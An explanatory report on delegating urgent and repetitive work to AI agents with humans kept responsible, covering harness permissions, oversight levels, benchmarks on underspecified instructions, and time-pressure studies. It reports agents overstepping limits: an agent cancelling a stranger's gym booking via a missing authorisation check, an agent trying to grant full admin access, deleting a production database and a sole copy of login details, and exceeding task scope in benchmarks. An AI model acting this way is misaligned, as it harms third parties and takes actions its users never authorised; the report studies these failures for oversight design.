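# Delegating urgent and repetitive tasks to AI agents while people stay responsible for the decisions

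## What is handed over and what the person keeps

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, without a person directing each step. Businesses and private users give agents work that comes too fast or too often for people, such as watching servers through the night, answering complaints, and testing and repairing software. Many of them promise that a person remains responsible for whatever the agent does. The value of that promise depends on where the person is involved in the agent's work and whether the work leaves them enough time and attention to judge.

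### How an agent works

Definitions of an AI agent differ on whether human oversight must be limited. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it act. It also cites the programmer Simon Willison's shorter definition, a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), by the legal scholars Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, adds the condition that an agent pursues complex goals with only limited human oversight. Anthropic's definition has no such condition, so it includes systems whose every step a person approves.

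A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, passes it information and enforces permissions. The harness sends the model the user's instruction and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and the values to use with it. The harness checks the call against its permissions, then runs it, blocks it, or holds it until a person agrees. It adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer or a question, or until somebody stops it. Every effect on the outside world passes through the harness, so permissions set there apply no matter what text the model produces.

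An online shop might use two agents. The server agent monitors the shop's computers. When one fails or shows signs of an attack, the agent can read its logs, cut it off from the network, shift its traffic to other machines and page an engineer. The refund agent handles refund requests. It can look up an order, compare the complaint with the shop's policy, pay the refund and write to the customer.

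The shop is imaginary, but AI agents already do similar work. Among 998,481 tool calls by outside customers' software, Anthropic found automated checks of system health and the sorting of customer-service requests, both towards the independent end of its ten-point autonomy scale. Agents that control prices have also been tried with customers who can talk to them. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how a Claude model running a vending machine in Anthropic's office gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

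A person can enter the loop at five points.

| Point of entry | Server agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | An engineer states which symptoms justify isolating a machine | A manager states who gets a refund, and up to what sum |
| Plan | The engineer reads the proposed steps before any of them runs | The manager reads the proposed way of sorting the day's claims |
| Single action | The harness holds the command to isolate one server until the engineer agrees | The harness holds one payment until a clerk agrees |
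| Result | The engineer checks that the attack has stopped and the shop still works | The clerk checks a sample of paid and refused claims |
| Repair | The engineer reconnects a healthy machine | The clerk pays a customer whom the agent wrongly refused |

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to approve a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The low rejection rate for single actions is partly justified, because most of them are harmless. But an isolated command, unlike a plan, often gives the reader nothing to disagree with.

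Repair helps only with reversible actions, meaning those that someone can undo in time and without too much expense or effort. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That estimate relies on Claude's own classification of each call in isolation, but whether an action is reversible often depends on what happens next. For example, an engineer can reconnect a shop's server in a minute, but the shop does not recover the orders it lost while the server was offline.

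### Carrying out and deciding

People can hand a task to an AI agent and still make many of the decisions in it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The average was about eight when users kept control of execution, and about sixteen when Claude made most of the planning decisions as well as the execution decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division in the company's own research, where agents carry out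 well-defined tasks while people set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

The division is not entirely clean, because a choice about how to do a task can have larger consequences than the choice of what to do. In one internal case described by Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account. An automatic check blocked the attempt. The employee had decided what access was needed and would have had good reason to think there was nothing else to decide.

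When a company says that a person "remains responsible", it can mean responsibility in the strict sense, accountability or liability. Responsibility in the strict sense means being rightly praised or blamed, and a driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message bears it. Accountability means having to explain and answer for an outcome. A head teacher answers to parents for an accident on a school trip, even if the head was not there. Liability means having to pay or make good under the law, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong, such as a shop owner whose customer slipped on a floor that an employee had left wet.

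When people do the work, the duty to compensate, the duty to explain and the blame often fall on the same person or on people close by. When agents do it, these are more easily separated. If the refund agent turns away a thousand honest customers, the shop may owe them money and the manager may have to explain, while nobody clearly deserves blame. Philosophers call this kind of harm a responsibility gap. Gardhouse and colleagues point to a further difficulty, the problem of many hands. The developer builds the AI system and the deployer uses it in its own work or service, and each knows and controls only part of what led to the harm.

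Three common terms describe how closely a person follows the agent's actions. With a human in the loop, an action waits until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the agent acts while a person watches and can step in. With humans out of the loop, nobody is watching closely enough to step in before an action takes effect, though someone may read the log later. The same agent can work in all three ways. The shop might let it issue refunds under $20 unwatched, have a clerk follow refunds of $20 to $200 on a screen, and require approval for anything larger.

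Published figures often rely on looser definitions of these terms. Anthropic reports that 73% of tool calls appear to have a human in the loop in some way, but those calls did not necessarily wait for someone's consent. Its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, for instance because the text it analyzed contained a message written by a person, and the company treats its estimates as an upper bound.

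### Too little time, or too many decisions

People are tempted to delegate urgent work and repetitive work for different reasons. Work is urgent when a person needs longer to judge a case properly than it takes for serious harm to set in. Suppose an engineer needs ten minutes to tell an attack from a faulty disk, and an intruder needs two minutes to reach the next server. A response that waits for the engineer's considered approval will come too late to protect that server.

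Repetitive work becomes too much for one person when the number of cases in a day, multiplied by the time each one takes, exceeds the hours that person can give them. If a shop receives 600 refund claims a day and each takes two minutes to review properly, the reviews take twenty hours. No single claim is urgent, and most customers can wait until the next day.

The shop could solve the refund problem by paying for two more clerks, reviewing only a sample of claims, or letting claims queue overnight. But hiring ten more engineers would not make any of them read a log faster, so the shop has to decide in advance what the server agent may do on its own. Counting the hours also leaves out approval fatigue, the decline in attention after many harmless requests. A clerk may stop judging claims carefully before running out of time.

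Urgent tasks can be hard to spot among repetitive ones. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, the software engineer Hochstein (2026) quotes an Anthropic engineer who compared agents to small children, who announce an unopened juice box with the same alarm as a bleeding finger. If an agent monitoring a server sends two hundred routine notices a day in the tone of an emergency, a real emergency will look like all the others. Hochstein argues that agents can't tell when an interruption is worth it because they lack a good model of what the person is doing at the moment.

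### How far delegation has gone

Anthropic's February 2026 study is still the most detailed public account of how people supervise agents. It draws on millions of interactions from two sources. In Claude Code, the company could follow whole sessions. Through its API, which other companies' software uses to call the Claude models, it saw thousands of different uses but only one tool call at a time.

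Most stretches of unsupervised work were short. Anthropic measured turns in Claude Code, each lasting from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds, so someone on the loop often has less than a minute to notice a mistake and stop it. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. Turn length did not jump when new models came out, so the company infers that users' trust and ambition contributed to the growth along with the models' ability.

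Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic attributes this to newcomers checking each action beforehand, and so rarely needing to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the product asks for approval by default, so part of the shift towards running without approval may just be people changing a setting.

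The interruptions are limited evidence of safety because the study does not measure how often they caught a harmful action. In the two most common cases, people were steering the work. They supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, and stepped in because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17%. Supervision also fell as tasks became more complex. On the API, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks and 67% in the most complex.

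The agent itself supplied some of the missing checks. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops, asked about a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and sought approval before acting in 11%. Anthropic says that it may not have stopped at the right moments.

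Software engineering made up nearly half of all tool calls on the API, and no other field exceeded a few percentage points. This limits how well the findings apply to other fields, where results can be harder to check. For example, people can't test whether a refund decision was fair the way a programmer tests code by running it.

Later figures show people handing over bigger tasks with less step-by-step approval. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that a model estimated would take an experienced person eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. EconoTimes (2026), in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, reports OpenAI's estimates that its agents completed 13% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without human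 intervention in March and 35% in October. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, which resembles the server agent's monitoring, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking most individual and small-team users of Claude Code to approve each action. By default, a second AI system now reviews the actions and blocks those it classes as risky. Manual approval returns only after repeated blocks. Before this change, a quarter of interactive sessions already began with permission prompts switched off.

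Delegated work has also spread beyond programming. In Anthropic's sample of Claude Code sessions, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that about a fifth of Codex's more than five million weekly users are knowledge workers other than developers.

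Inside the companies that build the agents, people have become the bottleneck. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees did. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports from the same study that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person. According to Hochstein's account of the study's figures, just reading a week of agent output would take 12 hours in marketing, 43 in finance and 424 in engineering and research. A week has only 168 hours, so an engineer there cannot review everything and has to choose what to look at.

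These are unusual workplaces. In the week that Johnston and colleagues examined, about two thirds of Codex users in other organisations never ran two agents at once, whereas nearly 29% of users at OpenAI ran five or more. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Kharazian (2026) doubts that agents do much work by themselves in ordinary businesses. Agents running around the clock should increase weekend use, yet Sunday's share of weekly AI use among the businesses in the data fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of company card payments. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most of the work. The data are evidence against round-the-clock "software factories", but weaker evidence about supervision. A reader pointed out under the post that if customers mostly write in on weekdays, an agent that closed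 every ticket alone would also be busiest from Monday to Friday.

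## Unclear instructions and how agents fill the gaps

A person's first decision in delegating a task to an agent is the instruction, and it may be their only one if nobody watches the agent work. People rarely write down everything they want. An instruction is underspecified when it leaves open what to do, what to do it to, or within what limits. The agent then has to decide for itself or ask the person.

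Instructions to the shop's refund agent could have four kinds of gap. "Sort out the complaints about the broken kettles" leaves the goal unclear, because the customers might be due money, a new kettle or an apology. "Refund Mrs Patel's order" leaves the target unclear if she placed three orders last month. "Apply the holiday returns policy" lacks context if the shop's files contain two versions and don't show which is in force. "Clear the backlog by tonight" doesn't limit what the agent may do, so it might pay sums that normally need a manager's approval, or reject claims without looking up the orders.

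Suppose the manager asks the agent to refund Mrs Patel but doesn't say which order. The agent can ask, refuse, or refund the latest order. If it refunds the latest order, it can tell the manager that it assumed she meant that one, or report only that the refund is done. The payment is the same either way, but stating the assumption lets the manager correct a mistake, provided she reads the message and can still get the money back.

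### Guessing at the target

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested what programming agents do with such gaps. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, contains 69 families of tasks from DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. Typical tasks are deleting old branches of a code repository, rolling back a release and silencing an alert. Each family is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or a tool's manual. Only the wording of the instruction changes within a family, while the files, the tools and the one correct action stay the same.

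The wording varies along three axes:

- Intent has four levels, from an explicit statement of the action to wording that leaves the agent to work out whether the user wants it to act now.
- Target also has four levels, from the full name of a unique object to phrases such as "the old one", which fit several objects.
- Blast radius, meaning how far the consequences of a mistaken action spread, has two levels: a contained development system, or a shared production system where nobody can undo the mistake.

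All the combinations together make 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts.

A program scored each run by identifying what had changed in the files and services, then checking those changes against a list of objects the agent should change and a list of those it should leave alone. A run counted as a safe success if the agent took only the intended action. If the agent acted on another object, the run counted as a wrong target. If it acted outside the permitted area, or used too broad a command on the right object, the run counted as exceeding the scope.

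Ji and colleagues switched off confirmation, so every command ran without a person's approval. They do not present their figures as a forecast for workplaces where somebody approves risky commands. They tested five pairings of model and harness, none of which used the strongest models of 2026.

Depending on the pairing, the agents acted in 48% to 83% of runs. When they acted, they crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. The paper's abstract omits the condition that the agents acted. Across all runs, they crossed at least one boundary in 27.0% to 46.3%.

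The axes had very different effects. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for the clearest wording and then the vaguest, or for the contained system and then the production system. The last three columns cover only the runs in which the agent acted.

| What varied | Agent acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Exceeded scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
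| Target | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Blast radius | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

Vague targets caused by far the most damage. In the logs, agents picked a plausible target from the surrounding files and acted on it without checking which one the user meant. They handled vague wording about the action better, as long as the target was unique. Even when the target was fully named, agents that acted still overstepped in about a third of runs.

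Blast radius made almost no difference to the agents' caution. Refusals rose only from 0.5% of runs to 1.0% when the instruction placed the operation on a production system. Some of this is defensible, because engineers do delete things on production systems, a clear order to do so is no reason to stop, and the pooled figures mix clear orders with vague ones. Blast radius was also a weaker test than the other two axes because it had only two levels. Still, on both kinds of system, agents exceeded the scope in more than half of the runs in which they acted, so they had plenty of occasions to hold back where a mistake would do the most damage. These results give people no reason to count on an agent to slow down near a production system. In 2026, an agent that was reportedly working on a test system deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS.

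The kind of system mattered much more than the warning in the instruction. When a task changed one self-contained object, such as a branch or a build file, agents exceeded the scope in 14% to 38% of runs. They did so in 60% of runs on systems that control releases and traffic, and in 77% on those that control infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. A setting in these systems affects much more than the object the user has in mind. The shop's server agent does this kind of work whenever it shifts traffic to other machines.

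### Finished work that breaks the limits

A user can also state a goal without saying how the agent should achieve it. In a case that became public in August 2026, an Australian man used an agent built with the open-source framework OpenClaw and running on Claude to book popular gym classes. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent found that the gym's software accepted bookings months further ahead than the gym allowed. The man was also fourth on a waitlist, and the agent cancelled the booking of the person in first place, which moved the man up to third.

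The software checked who was making the request for bookings and waitlist sign-ups, but not for cancellations. So the agent could remove a stranger but not put them back. When the man told it to undo the change, it replied that the stranger would have to rejoin at the end of the queue.

Accounts differ on what prompted the cancellation. According to The Next Web, the agent cancelled the booking to test what it could do, and the man then asked whether it could move him to the top. In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he asked first. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that the man had invited a workaround by asking for something the gym offered no legitimate way to do. That argument is much weaker if the agent acted before he asked. In both versions, he wanted a place in a class and had not approved removing anyone to get it.

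The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government cyber security agency, linked the case to specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves an objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user intended. ASD (2026) says ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries are among the factors that increase the risk. It recommends keeping a human in the loop, particularly where an agent deals with other people or outside services.

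TechRadar journalist Graham Barlow now tells agents in every prompt to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before taking any irreversible action. The first rule would have forbidden the cancellation, but the second might not have, because the agent cancelled the booking before discovering that it could not restore it.

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a larger experiment that tests missing constraints separately from missing goals. It uses seven versions of each of 48 tasks, such as setting folder permissions, transcribing audio and reporting on access logs. One version was complete. In each of the other six, the goal, the context (which here includes the target) or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Each of five models ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

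Each run received separate scores for completion and compliance, and had to meet both standards to count as a success. Completion meant that the agent produced the right output and took the required steps. Compliance meant that it stayed within the constraints of the complete version, whether or not it had seen them.

With full instructions, agents completed the task in 77.0% of runs and complied in 98.7%. Unclear goals, averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, lowered completion by 57.2 points, while compliance stayed above 92%. Unclear context also cut completion sharply, and agents used the most computing in these runs, perhaps because they searched for and compared possible sources. Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0 points. When the constraints were missing, agents completed the task in 77.5% of runs, slightly more than with full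 instructions, but complied in 4.7%, and no run achieved both.

That zero does not show disobedience, because nobody had told the agents the rule. Huang and colleagues had also supplied tools that reached protected information or acted outside the constraints, so a missing rule was more likely to matter than in ordinary work, where many unstated limits never become relevant. Still, the result shows that these agents seldom worked out the limits for themselves when a forbidden route was available.

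For a supervisor who sees only finished work, a missing limit is more dangerous than a missing goal. If the manager forgets to say what she wants, the refund agent delivers nothing, or something she can see is wrong. If she forgets to say that it must not open customers' payment histories, it may open them and still settle the claims, and the result looks the same to her as if it had not. In the experiment, nearly every run that agents completed under full instructions also complied with the constraints, so a finished task was good evidence of compliance. This was no longer true when the constraints were left out, and violations could be seen only in the log of actions.

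Stating the limits helps, though how much is uncertain. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that do more than the user asked. In one scenario, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder that holds two junk files, two project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of a live system's login details. Three of the four agent products they tested deleted the login details.

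Qu and colleagues ran 76 scenarios in two versions that were identical except that one included a passage stating what the user had authorised. Removing the passage raised the share of runs in which the agent did something unauthorised from 0.0% to 17.1% in Claude Code with GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, they had picked these scenarios by hand. In their main set of 500, where they also varied the phrasing, files and other features at random, the effect was much weaker, at 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6.

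Qu and colleagues conclude that testing an agent with its limits stated in the prompt reveals little about whether it would have found them unaided, because it only has to match its actions to the text. The finding is more encouraging for people writing instructions, but they have to think of the file with the login details beforehand.

### Whether agents ask, and whether it helps

People would have to anticipate less if agents asked whenever an instruction left something out, but some agents ask often and others hardly at all. In UnderSpecBench, agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38% of runs in one harness and 45% in another, while those running on DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. The harness can matter as much as the model. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness but in 10.5% in the open-source harness OpenCode, where it more often stopped after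 a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's harness makes asking easier by offering it as a ready-made action.

Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but the number didn't rise steadily as the intent became vaguer, and the amount of damage a mistake could do had little effect. Ji and colleagues attribute this to whether the agent has something specific to ask about. If three branches fit the description, the agent can list them and ask which one the user means. A vague purpose gives it no such list, and a dangerous setting doesn't necessarily mean that information is missing.

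Missing constraints are even harder for agents to ask about, because an agent that can already finish the task has no obvious reason to stop. Agents in AM-Bench got no reply to their questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of replies by assigning each run that included a question the same agent's average result on the complete version of the task. Estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, but only from 0.0% to 3.2% when constraints were missing, because agents rarely asked about them.

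This estimate assumes that every answer supplies all the missing information and that the agent uses all of it. Actual exchanges went less well in one study. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 website tasks, such as ordering food, sending an email or gathering information. Another model played 44 users, who put the tasks in their own words and answered the agents' questions. On average, agents met 69% of the requirements when given the original instruction and 44% when given a user's version.

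The agents could ask up to five questions per task, but they asked 609 in 3,330 runs, fewer than one for every five runs. Only 24% of those questions were about a requirement the user had left out. When Li and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting, its score on the users' requests did not improve (0.421, compared with 0.434 before).

Missing information was often not the main problem. In 59.9% of the cases where a user's version scored lower than the original, the agent acted on the user's request and still got it wrong. Only 17.1% were due solely to things the user never mentioned. In another 11.2%, the agent rightly stopped at the draft or review the user had asked for, but the scoring required a finished action. The simulated users also often missed unfinished work. On delivery, they judged 56% of 800 failed actions to be done. This fell to 27% once they saw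 what had changed on the website, although some of those were stops they had requested. Real users may be better or worse at spotting unfinished work.

There is little evidence for having agents state an assumption and carry on, though it seems a good compromise because the work continues and the person can still object. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. They began with 176 real queries that three junior researchers had later made more precise. The original queries most often lacked the scope of the question (such as a period or a population), the right technical terms, or the researcher's preferences for the answer. They then removed or blurred the same kinds of detail in existing test questions.

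Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing the gap. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports from agents that showed no sign of noticing. The stated assumptions may not have caused the loss, since Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the serious gaps and can fill the mild ones with a plausible reading. Citation accuracy did not measurably fall, so a reader could receive a well-sourced report that answers a different question from the one they had in mind.

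### The price of a question

When an agent asks more often, it spends more time waiting and interrupts the person's other work, and many of the questions turn out to be needless. A question can even make the result worse. When Li and colleagues forced GPT-6 Astra to ask about instructions that were already complete, its score on tasks such as sending or ordering something fell from 0.583 to 0.472. The simulated user had replied with constraints that were not in the original instruction. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, which followed the original instruction and gave no credit for meeting the new constraints.

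It makes sense for an agent to ask a question when the answer would improve what it does. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the expected result if the agent asks, minus the expected result if the same agent carries on from the same point without asking. In its example, a traveller is choosing between two flights with the same airline. Asking which airline they prefer reveals a preference but doesn't help them choose, whereas asking when they must arrive can settle the choice.

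They trained a small model by letting it continue from the same point with and without a question and comparing the outcomes. It had the best average score in all ten test settings, and on a travel-planning test it beat the next best method by 13.2 percentage points. By this definition, a question's value also depends on how well the agent uses the answer. An agent that ignores the reply gains nothing from asking, which fits the poor results of forced questions in PersonaCUABench.

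Some evidence suggests that agents can stop to ask without completing much less work. Qu and colleagues compared OpenHands, a harness that makes agents ask before continuing, with three harnesses that mostly let them carry on. Agents acted outside the authorised scope in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs in OpenHands and in 5.4% to 27.7% in the permissive harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. OpenHands also had the highest task completion rate, at 74.8%, against 69.9% to 73.5% for the others. But the OpenHands figures leave out runs that hit the time limit, which may hide some of the delay, and no one measured the time a person would spend answering.

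Answering an agent's questions can take hours when the work is repetitive. If the refund agent asked about one in ten of 600 daily claims and each answer took two minutes, the manager would spend two hours a day answering. If only a quarter of the questions concerned something she had left out, as in PersonaCUABench, she would spend an hour and a half of that on the other questions. But because the work is repetitive, many of the useful questions will be the same. Once she has decided whether the policy covers opened packages, she can add the answer to the instruction so the agent need not ask again.

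Asking and guessing can also burden different people. A message about the waitlist would have taken a minute of the gym user's evening, but the agent's guess made a stranger lose a place in the queue. A calculation that counts only the result for the user, like the one in CLEAT, would show little wrong with the agent's choice. Similarly, a hasty rejection at the shop spares the manager a question but leaves the customer worse off.

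When work is urgent, an agent has less room to ask about unclear instructions because the answer may come too late. So an engineer who wants the server agent to leave the payments machine alone has to say so in the instruction.

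## When an urgent task leaves no time for a human decision

If the instruction doesn't cover a case, the engineer can still decide it when it comes up, provided there is time. A person has time to decide only if:

time to notice + understand + choose + act < time until the harm is done

Suppose an attacker on one of the shop's servers needs 90 seconds to reach the next one. The engineer on call takes 60 seconds to notice the alert, 120 to read the logs and choose a response, and 30 to log in and isolate the server. That adds up to 210 seconds, so the attacker reaches the next server two minutes before the engineer isolates the first.

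A louder alarm and a one-button approval might cut the time spent noticing and acting to almost nothing, but the engineer would still need 120 seconds to judge an attack that reaches the next server in 90. Without those improvements, noticing and acting take up the whole 90 seconds. The engineer could save the next server only by approving the isolation without reviewing it, and the records would still show that a person had approved it.

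Understanding what is happening is the hardest part to speed up. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a supervisor has to keep an accurate mental picture of a large, mixed stream of information while also using the agent for their own work. The agent could summarise the logs, and the engineer might then decide in 20 seconds. But if the agent has mistaken a backup program for an attack, its summary will probably repeat the mistake.

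### Judging advice against the clock

Sometimes a person has only a little time to decide. Most experiments on decisions under time pressure have tested advice from AI rather than actions by agents. The tasks are similar because in both cases a person sees what the system proposes and has to accept or reject it.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked 316 people to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by following a set of logical rules. Some participants saw timers, including one that recommended spending no more than 60 seconds on each patient. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. The best medicine scored 1, the second-best 0.5 and a wrong one 0. Each pair of figures below gives the result without timers, then with them.

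| Help from the AI | Average score | Seconds per patient | Followed wrong or second-best advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice shown at the start | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice shown after the person's own answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

People in a hurry who got the AI's advice scored far better than those working alone, and slightly better than the AI's own average of 0.70. But when they saw the advice at the start, time pressure made them much more likely to follow poor advice. Making them answer before seeing the advice reduced this problem but added about 14 seconds per patient.

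In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed sessions. They did not follow poor advice significantly more often when timed, but those who had worked with a timer kept their faster habits after it was removed. If that also happens at work, an engineer who handles many emergencies may start to hurry through alerts that leave plenty of time.

Experts also rely more on AI under time pressure, though the effect can be modest. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The experts' average reliance on the AI, measured from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its estimate), rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

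The AI improved participants' accuracy overall, but in about 7% of assessments they gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. The countdown didn't make this more frequent, but it was associated with larger errors when it happened. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. There were only 19 such cases in each condition, so the difference may be due to chance.

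A person with the final say can also make the result worse. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. The participants decided whether each pair showed the same person, saw the answer from a simulated recognition system, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Its help improved their accuracy most when they had seen the faces for only two seconds. Their final answers were still less accurate on average than the system alone, and they struggled to correct its errors at every viewing time.

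*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* found that high time pressure did not make participants more dependent on an automated aid, although some earlier studies had found that it did. The aid was only 85% reliable and participants were more accurate without it, so they had good reason not to depend on it. The time pressure was also weaker than in some of those studies.

Evidence from everyday AI use suggests that people rely on AI more when they have less time. In *Offloading Score* (2026), users who had less time delegated more of the task and reused the AI's output with fewer changes. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee agents, said they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the agent had produced its output.

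More time doesn't necessarily make people better judges. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer rejected more wrong advice, but also more correct advice.

The strongest evidence for AI advice in an emergency comes from *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 35 doctors and other clinicians had limited time to decide whether each of 12 simulated trauma patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times higher with a display that summarised the patient's condition and recommended a treatment than with no help, even though a quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Clinicians took no longer to decide when they used the display.

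But in 134 of the 408 decisions that came with a recommendation, the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared. The display could not recommend anything until it had enough information about the patient, so the time allowed for a decision must also include the wait for advice.

### Four ways to act in time

When an urgent task leaves no time for a human decision, an organization has four options. It can decide beforehand what the agent may do, let the agent take a temporary step, give people a short period to object, or accept the delay of waiting for a person to decide.

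**Pre-authorisation** is a person's decision, made in advance, that the agent may take a stated action under stated conditions. For example, the engineer might allow the server agent to isolate any machine that suddenly starts encrypting large numbers of files, except the payments machine. The engineer can take a week over this decision, but must make it for a kind of event without knowing the details of each case. A colleague may install a new backup program next month that also encrypts files, which the engineer could not have known when writing the rule. The agent could then isolate a machine that is only running a backup, and whoever is on call that night might know about the program but have no time to intervene.

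The engineer's rule of isolating servers immediately saves money only if enough of the alarms are real. Suppose isolating a healthy server costs the shop $500 in lost orders, and letting a real attack spread costs $9,500. If *p* is the share of alarms that are real, immediate isolation is cheaper on average when *p* × 9,500 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 500, that is, when more than 5% of alarms are real. The rule can therefore be sensible even if nine alarms in ten are false. But if the new backup program sets off a hundred false alarms a night, the share of real alarms will fall below 5%, and the same rule will cost more than it saves.

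**A holding action** stops the harm from growing while leaving the main decision open. The server agent isolates a machine but doesn't wipe it, and the refund agent holds a suspicious payment without rejecting the claim. Security products already work this way. For example, Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption can cut off devices and disable user accounts during an attack. Security staff can exempt particular devices or accounts beforehand and reverse these steps afterwards.

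Holding actions can also do harm. The shop loses orders while a server is offline, and an attacker who learns what triggers the isolation could fake the symptoms to make the agent take healthy machines offline. A hold that nobody reviews becomes a decision. If a customer's refund stays "pending" for a month, the shop has in effect refused it for that month. Some harms can't be put on hold, since isolating a server doesn't undo the theft of a customer list that an intruder has already copied. Gardhouse and colleagues raise the same problem with stop switches and rollbacks, which may come too late when an agent's action is irreversible.

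**A veto period** means that the agent announces an action and goes ahead unless somebody objects. If the server agent needs ten seconds to isolate a machine, it can wait at most 80 seconds for an objection and still finish before the attack spreads. The engineer needs 180 seconds to notice the alert, read the logs and choose, so silence after 80 seconds doesn't mean that the engineer agrees. A veto can work if someone is already watching and the mistake is easy to recognise, or if the period is much longer. For example, a clerk has all day to object to a refund that goes out at midnight, but may stop reading the notices after seeing hundreds of harmless ones.

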